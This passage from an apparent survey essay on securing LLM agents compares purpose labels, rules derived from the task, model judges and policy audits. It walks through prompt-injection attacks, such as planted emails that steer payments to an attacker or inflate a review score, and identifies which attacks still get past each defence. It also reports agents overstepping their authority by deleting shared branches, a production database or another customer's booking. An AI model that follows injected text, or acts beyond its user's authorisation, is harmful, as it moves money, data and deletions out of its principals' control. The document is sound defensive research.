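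But the formal definition has trouble with a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. Driving to either city would be cheaper than flying, but he has time for both engagements only if he flies to both. It is unclear whether the Washington flight was for the lecture, because he would have driven if the lecture had been his only engagement, yet the flight didn't help him get to New York. Under the formal definition, each flight serves both purposes, so the conference might have to pay for his flight to New York, which seems absurd. Tschantz and colleagues could not resolve the case and concluded that people probably don't plan by weighing purposes together.

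An agent's action can often serve more than one purpose, because the agent acts for both an operator and a user. When a shop's agent offers a discount, the purpose may be to give the customer a better price, to keep the shop from losing the sale, or both.

*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, a follow-up by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, extends the account from actions to the use of information. This requires a more complex model, in which the planner sees only part of the current state.

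### Labels, declarations and workflows

Since working out a purpose from behaviour is so difficult, an operator might instead attach purposes to data, roles or tools in advance. Some database systems label each piece of data with its permitted purposes, label each job role with purposes too, and give staff access when the two match. Tschantz and colleagues point out that these systems include no method for choosing the labels, and that somebody in a role can act in ways that do not fit the role's purpose. A physician with the label "treatment" can look up a neighbour's data for some other reason. Labelling the send_money tool "refunds" would have the same weakness, because the label describes the tool's normal use and an attacker's payment would carry it too.

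A checker can also make the agent declare its purpose. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a checker that requires every call to come with a declared intent from a list for that tool. In the paper's banking policy, the list for sending money is "pay a bill" and "send a payment". If the call passes all the checks, the agent receives a signed permission that lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.

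An agent misled by a planted email can declare "pay a bill" just as easily as one that hasn't been misled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say the declaration is not trusted, because the model supplies it. The declaration still has limited uses. A permission issued for one declared purpose cannot be used for another, and a person can later compare the logged declaration with what happened.

AgentCap uses a different check against the theft, based on where the recipient's details came from. It rejects a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted material, such as the text of an email, and accepts it if the recipient also appears in the user's request or in a field that the operator has marked as trusted. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, AgentCap's checks together cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. Task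 success barely changed under attack but fell by 7.2 points without attacks. With the older GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded. Some of those aimed only to change what the agent told the user, and others used an argument or a field that the policy did not cover. The experiment did not measure whether the declared intents contributed to these results.

A rule checker can also see where a recipient's details came from, which is very useful but isn't the same as knowing what the payment is for. In a refund, the account number usually comes from the bank's records, so the operator would have to mark that field as trusted. An attacker who had first sent the user a small payment would then presumably pass the check, like the one remaining theft among the 100 payments.

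De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, also reject relying on declarations alone, because people can claim false purposes. They define a purpose as a workflow, a set of tasks with rules about their order and who may do them. Completing the workflow achieves the purpose. When somebody asks to do a task for a stated purpose, the system checks whether that person may do the task with that data, and whether anyone could still complete the workflow afterwards.

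Their example is a company that finds jobs for students. An employee interviews the student, and the company reads the student's work history and (if the student agrees) exam results. A different employee must search for jobs, and the interviewer must present them. Suppose Bob is the only employee with the necessary rights. The checker refuses his first request, to interview the student, because nobody could later carry out the search. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but Bob would be getting personal data for a purpose that the company cannot achieve.

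This improves on a declaration because the checker can now reject some claims as impossible. The time needed for each request can grow exponentially with the size of the workflow and its staffing rules, although a short workflow should be manageable. The result has the same asymmetry as an audit. If the company has enough staff, Bob can interview a student and read her history out of curiosity, because the job search could still go ahead. Schneider's theorem implies that the checker also cannot make him finish the search.

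Labels, declarations and workflows therefore all supply a claim about purpose, but they differ in how much of it a checker can test. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, think that product names hide this difference. They discuss Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026 for purchases by agents. By their account, it uses cryptography to tie a purchase to limits the user approved, such as the amount, merchant and time window. It also includes the user's instructions in ordinary language, with no claim that these are enforced. Bhatia and Neuman do not object to the engineering, but they worry that auditors and customers will take "verifiable intent" to mean that somebody has verified what the user wanted.

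Bhatia and Neuman also argue that anyone can check later whether a purchase stayed within budget, but not whether it was what the user wanted, because the user's opinion will depend partly on how things turned out. This is convincing for a choice between two hotels but much less so for theft, where the victim's word is good evidence. They also say that intent has no formal definition. Tschantz and colleagues did give one for purpose, but applying it requires knowing the plan in somebody's head, so purpose is still hard to check in practice.

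Bhatia and Neuman propose that systems report whether an action passes the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of whether it fits the user's intent. They would require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. This seems sensible, though they admit that nobody has the data to calibrate such an estimate properly.

### Does the operator need to know the purpose?

A rule checker often does not need to know what an action is for. If an outcome is unacceptable whatever the reason for it, the operator can name the outcome and forbid it. For example, a shop that allows refunds only to the card used for the purchase does not need to work out why its agent proposes a refund. A planted instruction might still trigger a refund that nobody is owed, but it could not send the money to a stranger. The rule also blocks some legitimate refunds, such as when a customer has closed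 the card.

Tschantz and colleagues similarly suggested that, because ulterior motives are so easy to deny, organisations might do better to use purpose as a guide when writing practical rules than to audit it directly. For example, a hospital can ban physicians from referring patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion. Auditors then don't have to guess at anyone's motives, though the rules will block some honest referrals.

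The method of Tschantz and colleagues can also help people write such rules. They considered a regional organisation that stores medical records, which physicians may read only for treatment. A physician might read the file of someone who is not yet a patient, in case that person comes in later, or spend the time on medical literature, which helps with every patient. If the chance that a visit will be from this particular person is 1 in 10,000, reading the file is justified only if it would improve that person's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. This will hardly ever be true, so the organisation can adopt a simple rule against reading a stranger's file without a specific reason to expect that person to visit. A checker can enforce most of this rule using the appointment book.

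Some of the law cannot be reduced to rules like this. *Privacy through Accountability*, which describes the same line of research, reports a complete formal version of the HIPAA Privacy Rule and of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law on financial privacy. Its algorithm automatically checks conditions such as timing and returns those about purposes and beliefs for somebody to check by other means.

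Even knowing an action's purpose would not be enough to decide whether to allow it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, notes that a call can be relevant to the user's task without the user having the authority to make it. The gym assistant that removed a stranger from a waiting list was serving its user's purpose, so a check on purpose might have let it through, whereas a rule against changing other customers' bookings would have stopped it.

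*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that users cannot list every permission in advance and that checking against rules is inadequate, so the core problem is to judge whether an action fits the user's intent. That is fair for a general assistant, but one of the two approaches the paper recommends is for people to express their intent through policies, approvals and limits on scope, all of which a rule checker can enforce.

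*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) focuses on the purpose of the deployed agent, which its operator knows in advance. It separates legitimate requests from deliberate misuse, outright attacks, and harmless requests outside the agent's job. This could catch someone using an airline's booking agent to write essays, but it would do little for a personal assistant, whose job includes both summarising email and sending money.

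Some harms escape both approaches. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews scientific papers. One paper's author inserts a sentence saying that leading experts regard the paper as the best work in the field, and the agent gives it a higher score. The operator cannot forbid high scores, because some papers deserve them. The agent has not strayed from its purpose either, because its user asked for a review and it is writing one.

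Qu and colleagues define the missing property by comparing two runs. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the material the agent must read, *δ* an irrelevant addition to it, and *J* the agent's decision. The decision is sound if, for every such addition:

J(*q*, *d* with *δ* added) = J(*q*, *d*)

A checker given only the run with the flattering sentence has nothing to compare the score with. Checking each tool call against the user's goal would not help either, because the user wanted a review submitted.

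## Can the user's task be turned into rules?

A language model can write a separate set of rules for each task from the user's request. It writes them before the agent starts work, so it never reads the emails or web pages where an attacker might have planted instructions. Code then enforces the rules. They allow send_money when the user asks for a refund but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox, so an attempted theft during the summary fails. This works well when the request contains the details the rules need, but many requests don't. For example, someone who asks an agent to pay a bill rarely includes the account number.

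The case for such rules rests on how little an action reveals by itself. For *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), one author looked for an honest user who might want the same thing as the attacker in each of the 45 attacker goals from two tests of prompt injection, and found a plausible one every time. Changing the recipient of a recurring payment is a typical attack, but a tenant does the same when the landlord's billing details change. Moving $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 looks like money laundering, but a house buyer might do it to stay within a daily transfer limit. The exercise proves only that such users could exist, and a bank might reasonably block the instalments even for an honest user. But whether to allow the change of recipient depends heavily on who asked for it.

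### Rules from a request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a prototype from Google. The model that writes Conseca's rules receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, and any other material the developer trusts. In the prototype, this material included the user's name, the date, the email addresses in the system and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. Trusting more material makes the rules fit better but gives attackers more places to hide instructions, and even an email address can be long enough to hold one.

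In one example, Alice asks the agent to find her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. Conseca's model writes these rules, among others:

- **send_email:** allowed if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work.com address and the subject contains "urgent".
- **delete_email:** never allowed.

Each rule comes with a reason in plain English, such as that the task involves no deletion, so that a person can check it.

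These rules would stop the agent from sending Alice's mail outside the company or emptying her inbox, but not from sending a confidential file to the wrong colleague under the subject "urgent". They would also block a reply to an urgent email whose subject line lacked that word. The model has replaced Alice's idea of urgency with a rough approximation that code can check.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email, such as removing duplicate files and emailing the user a list of them. They ran each task five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

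| Rules | Average number of tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

The strict fixed rules scored zero because every task required a change. Task-derived rules did about as well as the permissive fixed ones. Rules didn't cause most of the failures, since the agent couldn't finish six of the tasks even without them.

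For the last column, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email from an employee who wanted all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities forwarded to him. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This is the right pattern, though it comes from one planted email. The exception is a little worrying, because a user who makes that request gives authority to anyone who can send an email that looks urgent.

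### The refund as a policy

Conseca judges each call separately, but a refund depends on what the agent finds along the way. The request "refund the person who sent me money last week" doesn't identify the person or the amount. Rules that look only at the request would have to permit send_money with any recipient and any amount. Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues built, gets around this by letting a rule refer to results that do not exist yet. In its notation, a policy for the refund could look like this:

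```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sent_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(received_last_week))
```

The full stop between the two calls means "and then", so the agent must read the transactions before it pays. It can pay only once. The label @history stores the list of transactions. The model also writes the two predicates, which are short Python functions that check that the proposed recipient and amount appear in last week's transactions in that list.

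The model that writes the rules is not given the transactions. It specifies where the recipient must come from, and the checker looks up the value during the run. Text in a planted email can't change that rule. But because each predicate here tests only one argument, the policy would accept one person's account with another person's amount. If an attacker had sent the user $1 last week and a friend had sent $500, a hijacked agent could pay the attacker $500.

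Now suppose the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, and the refund is one of the items. The request doesn't indicate which tools the agent will need, so Sapien's policy permits only the call that fetches the list and leaves a gap after it. Once the list arrives, the rule-writing model treats its text as if the user had typed it and writes the refund policy above, which Sapien inserts into the gap. Tiffany and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user chose to delegate to the list. If an attacker can edit the list, the rules will permit whatever the attacker adds, but that attacker could just write "pay me" as a task and wouldn't need a prompt injection.

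The user might also want the agent to email the sender an explanation of the refund. Code can restrict the email to the right address but can't check whether the explanation is accurate. A Sapien policy can check this by asking a language model a yes-or-no question and giving it only the texts it has to compare. Those texts may contain an injection that makes the model wrongly approve the email. But the model's answer can only add a restriction, so the agent could still send only one email, to the right address.

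### How many attacks the rules exclude

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks. One is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank, and has 97 user tasks, most of which take only a few steps. *AgentDojo* pairs these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and plants the attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. Code checks the final state of the simulation to see whether the user, the attacker or both got what they wanted.

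*The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced Toolathlon, which has longer tasks spread over 32 applications and 604 tools. The best model at the time completed 38.6% of the tasks. Toolathlon contains no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212, most of which misuse tools that the task needs anyway. In one, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants the summary to present a rejected candidate as a strong hire.

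They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely and could fool every model that read hostile text during the run. They then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a much harder test than the usual one, which measures how often an agent falls for an attack. In the usual test, many attacks fail because the agent ignores them.

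| Rules written for each task | AgentDojo attacks ruled out | Toolathlon attacks ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 82.7–86.8% | 22.5–35.0% |
| Sapien policy | 93.2–95.2% | 62.5–85.0% |

The ranges cover four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Toolathlon ranges come from only 40 attacks per model. Tiffany and colleagues ran all 212 attacks only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, where Sapien ruled out 64.6% of them and the list of tools ruled out 32.4%.

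AgentDojo is an easy test for rules of this kind. Its attacks usually need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so a list of allowed tools is enough to block most of them. Toolathlon is a more informative test, where between 15% and 37.5% of the attacks remained possible, depending on the model.

More than 80% of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on meaning. Usually the harm was in something the agent wrote, like the interview summary, and no rule in code could distinguish a good summary from a corrupted one. In other cases, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document that the attacker controlled. A single goal accounted for 36% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo. It only requires the agent to output a certain sentence, which the agent can do without calling a tool.

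Sapien did little damage to legitimate work. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with rules than without. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks that all four models attempted, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with rules and 45 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Most losses happened because the rule-writing model had to guess what the data would look like. In one case it required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed "London Luxury".

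More precise rules can be less restrictive. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model that wrote plain lists of tools left out send_email, because it could permit the tool only for all recipients or for none. The task required a reply, so the agent failed it. Sapien permitted email only after the agent had read the list, and only to the sender.

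The main drawback is that tasks take longer. AgentDojo tasks took an average of 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without rules. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

### Revising the rules during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also starts from the user's request but can revise the rules after each step. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list says to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. When the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model tightens the rule so that messages can go only to that name. Then one of the recent emails contains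 a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, which may lead the model to propose adding send_email as well.

The model reads untrusted material when it proposes these revisions, so Progent does not let it loosen the rules by itself. Let A(*P*) be the set of calls that a policy *P* permits. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

A revised policy needs no approval if it permits only actions that the previous policy already permitted. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, checks this. Any other revision needs approval, which the user can give case by case or in advance.

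On AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer. But Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. With that setting, the solver's comparison prevents nothing, so the 1.0% measures how well GPT-4o writes rules and is weak evidence about the guarantee. The first policy, without revisions, brought the rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, which seems manageable, provided the person reads them.

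### The bill that names no account

Yu and colleagues compared Progent, which derives its rules from the user's task, with NOMOS, their own checker with fixed rules, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The same small open model, gemma-4-26B, served as the agent throughout and also wrote Progent's rules.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
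| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

With only 16 tasks, the difference between Progent and NOMOS in the last column could be chance. The difference under attack probably is not.

Sixteen of 288 attacks succeeded against Progent, all on tasks where the user's request doesn't specify the recipient's account. Nine came from a task in which the user wants a bill paid like last month, three from a task that asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called bill-december-2023.txt, and four from refunds in which the agent has to find the recipient in the transaction history. Rules derived from these requests have to allow any recipient, so they also allow payments to the attacker's account.

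NOMOS lets the agent pay only accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. This rule doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request, and it blocked all 37 attempts to pay the attacker in those four tasks. It also blocked the legitimate payment in the bill-file task, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill. In eight of the 288 attacks, the agent sent the money the attacker had asked for to somebody already in the history. AgentDojo doesn't count these as successful attacks, since the attacker got nothing, but the user presumably didn't want those payments.

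The comparison is a little unfair to Progent. Yu and colleagues were testing their own product, and they could run only the version of Progent in which a model writes all the rules. A small model also writes weaker rules than GPT-4o. But a better model could not have put an account number into the rules if the request didn't contain one.

Sapien's stored values would solve part of this problem. For the refunds and the bill like last month's, a rule could tie the recipient to the transaction history, much as NOMOS does. For the bill in the file, a rule could require the account number to appear in that file. This would permit the legitimate payment that NOMOS refused. It would also permit a theft if the attacker had added text to the bill, because the supplier's account number and the attacker's would then be in the same document. The user, or someone else who knows the supplier, would have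 to confirm the right one.

An operator can combine the two kinds of rule. Progent can apply a layer of fixed rules first, and the task's rules cannot allow anything that this layer forbids. But if the fixed layer explicitly allows a call, Progent skips the task's rules for that call, so a broad fixed permission to send money would remove the protection those rules provide. In their AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues gave fixed permissions only for harmless tools that read information.

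### Where the understanding has gone

The checker in these systems still only compares names, numbers and strings, with no representation of what a refund is. The model that writes the rules now interprets the user's task.

Turning the request into rules still has some value. The rule-writer translates one request, whereas the agent makes many decisions and can drift or improvise along the way. In Conseca, and in Sapien apart from delegated lists, the rule-writer also isn't exposed to hostile text. Finally, a person can read the rule-writer's short document before the agent acts, but can't review the agent's behaviour in advance.

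The proof that behaviour cannot reveal purpose still holds, because the user's request is just one more visible fact. The request distinguishes the refund from the inbox summary, but not two payments made under the same request, such as the right and wrong payments for the December bill.

Nobody writes or reviews these rules the way an operator does with fixed ones, and they can vary from run to run. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write rules for the same AgentDojo functions several times, with its randomness set to zero. The average similarity between versions was about 0.76, with structure fairly stable at 0.91 but meaning at only 0.60. Two users who make the same request may therefore get different protection. A company that finds a mistake in one user's rules can't correct it for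 everyone, because the next user's rules will be new.

Gong and colleagues propose a compromise called CSAgent. Before release, a model predicts the intents a user might have for each function and writes rules for each intent. For deleting a file, the predicted intents include:

- **Clean up temporary files:** the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough.
- **Remove a specific file:** the user must have mentioned the file, and the system must not depend on it.
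- **Organise files:** the file must be a confirmed duplicate or out of date, and a recent backup must exist.

When a request arrives, another model only has to select the intents that match it and extract details such as a file name. Developers can read the rules in advance and correct them for all users at once. But a person or a model has to identify each intent beforehand. If a request matches none of them, CSAgent stops and asks the user or tells the agent to plan again.

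On AgentDojo, 1.97% of attacks succeeded against CSAgent, compared with 47.18% without a defence and 4.82% with a system that Gong and colleagues built to write rules during the task. But agents under attack completed 35.48% of their tasks with CSAgent, down from 53.75%. Part of this drop occurred because the experiment ended a task at the first refusal. Most of the rest came from tasks that depend on emails and web pages, which CSAgent did not trust.

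### Vague requests and mistaken ones

Some requests are too vague for any model to determine what the user wants from the request alone. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of "handle my inbox", which could justify almost anything an email program can do. Sapien permits every action that fits the request rather than guessing what the user meant, so vague requests produce loose rules.

A request can also seem precise and still be ambiguous. If the user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox holds emails from two people called Bob, Sapien's rules permit a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker who chose the name on purpose. The rule-writer cannot detect this because it hasn't seen the inbox. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect vague requests and ask the user to clarify before it writes the rules. That would help with "handle my inbox", but the question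 of which Bob the user meant would have to wait until the agent had found both.

Mistaken requests are even harder to handle. If the user names the wrong file for deletion, rules derived from the request will permit the deletion, because they can't be more accurate than the request. Tiffany and colleagues recommend a separate confirmation step for drastic actions, such as a large transfer or the deletion of a code repository, even when they are within the task. Whether that step is needed depends on how reversible the action is and how much risk the user accepts, and the request seldom includes either.

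Siu and colleagues distinguish the agent's objective from its individual actions. An agent told to free up storage space may delete the production database. It is still pursuing its user's objective, but the deletion goes far beyond what that objective authorises. Task-derived rules can prevent this if the rule-writer foresaw it and restricted deletion to certain folders, but not if they permit deletion in general.

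### Judging each action against the request

A developer can have a model check each action against the user's request just before the action takes effect, instead of writing rules in advance. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this in a feature called auto mode. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most of the company's non-enterprise plans since August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

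In the design that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, fixed rules first let through actions that can do little damage, such as reading files or editing code inside the project. Everything else goes to the judge. The judge starts with a quick pass, under instructions to block when in doubt. This pass clears most actions, and the judge reasons at length only about the ones it flags. If the judge blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

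The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions, and removes the agent's commentary because it might persuade the judge to make a bad decision. Google similarly gives Chrome's User Alignment Critic a description of each proposed action but no unfiltered web content. As with the bill payment, the drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user didn't name, Anthropic's judge can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

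Anthropic's judge handles vague requests more strictly than Sapien does. It treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the deletion would be hard to reverse and the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

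In one of Anthropic's experiments, a version of the judge that was given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Giving the judge the user's request mainly helped it allow legitimate work.

It also led the judge to make a new kind of mistake. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, but it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes to code, has not agreed to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the judge's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its side effects.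 A rule checker that ties confirmation to the exact action, as LeanGuard does, would not make this mistake, though it would have to interrupt the user more often.

People are not very careful reviewers, which limits human review as an alternative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, so the true gap may be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

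Auto mode's record against prompt injection is less informative than it looks. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against the company's recent models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded with no permission checks, so the models resisted nearly all attacks without auto mode's help.

The finding about inattentive reviewers also affects Progent, whose guarantee depends on somebody reading each expansion. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but people still seem to read a plan more carefully than repeated approval prompts. A short set of rules for one task, shown once at the start, is closer to a plan, so users may read it more carefully too.

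## What happens when the rules, or the facts behind them, are incomplete?

A rule checker can reach the wrong verdict even if its code has no bugs and every tool call passes through it. The rules may not cover the case, they may be written incorrectly, or the checker may lack a fact they depend on. A missing rule needs a decision from the operator, a mistaken rule needs a correction, and a missing fact needs a better record. Adding a rule after every incident won't help much if the checker can't determine which documents are confidential.

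### Cases that the rules do not cover

Most operators start from a policy meant for human staff, who can ask a supervisor about an odd case. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audits the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark, clause by clause. It marks each point where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text, and sorts these gaps into five kinds.

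| Kind of gap | What is missing | Example from the airline policy | Found in both policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | No clause covers the situation | If the agent may not change a ticket, may it cancel the ticket and book another? | 4 |
| Silence on an edge case | A clause covers the topic but not this boundary | Does a change that costs nothing still need a payment method? | 6 |
| Implicit precondition | A rule relies on something the policy never defines | When does the 24-hour cancellation window start? | 4 |
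| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear, but not whether an agent may apply one after another | May a customer upgrade a ticket and then change it? | 3 |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give opposite answers | Does a condition on insurance limit who may cancel, or only who gets a refund? | 0 |

Cao counted 17 gaps, 15 in the airline's policy and two in the shop's. Cao excluded the insurance conflict because the benchmark's answer to the related task was wrong under any interpretation.

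In the upgrade example, the airline's cheapest fare is basic economy. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it lets any customer, including one with a basic economy ticket, change cabin while keeping the same flights. Suppose a customer upgrades to economy and then asks for a different flight. The ticket is no longer basic economy, so the ban seems not to apply. But the airline may have meant the ban to cover any ticket originally sold as basic economy, and the policy doesn't settle the question.

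The benchmark's tasks give opposite answers on whether a customer with a basic economy ticket can upgrade it and then change flights. In one task, a customer wants to move his party of three to a nonstop flight and will pay for an upgrade if necessary. The expected solution is to upgrade the tickets and then change the flights. In another, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund and then for a later flight, and the agent is expected to refuse both. When the benchmark's maintainers revised these tasks, they kept the opposite answers and changed the customers' instructions to fit. The first customer now asks for an upgrade followed by a change, and the second refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. The maintainers did not change the policy, so it still doesn't settle the question for other customers with basic economy tickets.

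Cao suggests settling both tasks with a single sentence saying that the agent should not propose an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for one. This is sensible guidance for a person, but a rule checker could enforce it only if it had a record of who first raised the idea. That information is in the conversation, not the reservation.

Turning the ban into code also settles the question, often without anyone noticing. If the rule checks the reservation's current cabin, it allows a flight change after an upgrade from basic economy, but if it checks the fare the customer originally bought, it blocks the change.

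To measure the effect on agents, Cao ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times each on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Five of the gaps affected seven airline tasks. Agents succeeded in 37% of runs on those seven and 51% on the rest. This difference is weak evidence that the gaps caused the failures, because a task could count as affected only if at least one run had failed, which lowers the average for affected tasks. Some of the failures also had other causes. For example, Kimi's runs on one task all ended in errors before it reached the ambiguous clause.

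The models' own explanations are better evidence. GPT-5 and Mistral treated an upgrade as the way to make a ticket changeable. Kimi wrote in one task that the restriction would still apply after an upgrade, but in another it tried upgrading a ticket in order to change it.

The two gaps in the retail policy affected no tasks, because the shop's tools close both. For example, the policy does not say whether a customer may cancel an order after modifying it. But a modified order is no longer "pending", and the tools reject any attempt to cancel it. Every agent therefore gets the same result, however it interprets the policy, though this may not be the result the shop would have chosen. The airline's tools leave more to the agent, and the airline's policy states that they do not check who is eligible to cancel. Cao suspects that complicated policies are harder to build into tools, but two businesses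 are too few to test this.

### Rules that somebody wrote down wrongly

A policy can also give a clear answer that the operator never intended. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, a paper from Google Cloud, separate the written policy from the required policy, meaning what the organisation actually wants. Each can be treated as a function that takes a state of the world *s* and an action *a* and returns permit or deny. The mistakes are then the cases where the two functions disagree:

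mistakes = {(*s*, *a*) : written(*s*, *a*) ≠ required(*s*, *a*)}

Choi and colleagues found three common patterns in the same airline and retail policies. A policy may give examples that a reader takes for a complete list. It may state a ban but omit a legitimate exception. For example, the shop lets customers exchange an item only for a different version, so a customer with a broken chair can't get the same chair. Or a policy may accidentally make one thing depend on another. The airline's clause on delayed flights, read literally, offers a certificate only to customers who also want to change or cancel.

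A rule checker that enforces the text exactly will repeat every such mistake. A proof that the checker follows its rules, like the one for LeanGuard, does not prevent this, because the mistakes are in the rules themselves.

It can be hard to establish the required policy. Choi and colleagues assume that the airline wants to compensate delayed passengers whether or not they change their plans, because the benchmark's original answer did so. The benchmark's maintainers later removed the certificate from that answer, and Cao's suggested wording also denies it to anyone who keeps the booking. Careful readers have therefore disagreed about the policy. Nobody can ask the airline, because it is fictional, but a real operator could settle the question in one sentence once somebody notices it.

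PolicyBank tries to make such corrections last. A developer test-runs the agent and comments on its mistakes, and a second model uses these comments to rewrite the agent's notes on the policy. Choi and colleagues then gave the agent new tasks that tested for the same mistakes. In the airline domain, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on these tasks rose from 1% to 74%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the exact correction. Their claim that PolicyBank closes up to 82% of the gap is based on this result. When the developer reported only pass or fail, the rate was 31%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on someone explaining what the agent should have done, and each new task came straight after the one that had prompted the explanation. The experiment is good evidence that a model can apply a correction to similar cases, but not that it can find the mistake by itself.

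Even when the policy is right, its translation into code can contain errors. Wool's audits found many errors in firewall rules that administrators wrote by hand, and language models make errors too. For NOMOS, Yu and colleagues had a model extract candidate rules from each policy five times, then ran mechanical checks on the results.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the very tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
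| The rule demands confirmation just to read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system can satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Candidates repaired or rejected | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

The login rule described earlier, which stopped customers from logging in until they had logged in, is in the first row. NOMOS detects this problem with a table that lists which tools can make each condition true. If a rule waits for a condition and also blocks a tool that could make that condition true, the check removes that tool from the rule.

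The percentages count a rule once for each time the model proposed it. After the checks, a vote and the merging of duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues turned all the checks off, and eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A stronger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its airline rules would have blocked all 14 tools because it required a login, and the airline's system has no login tool.

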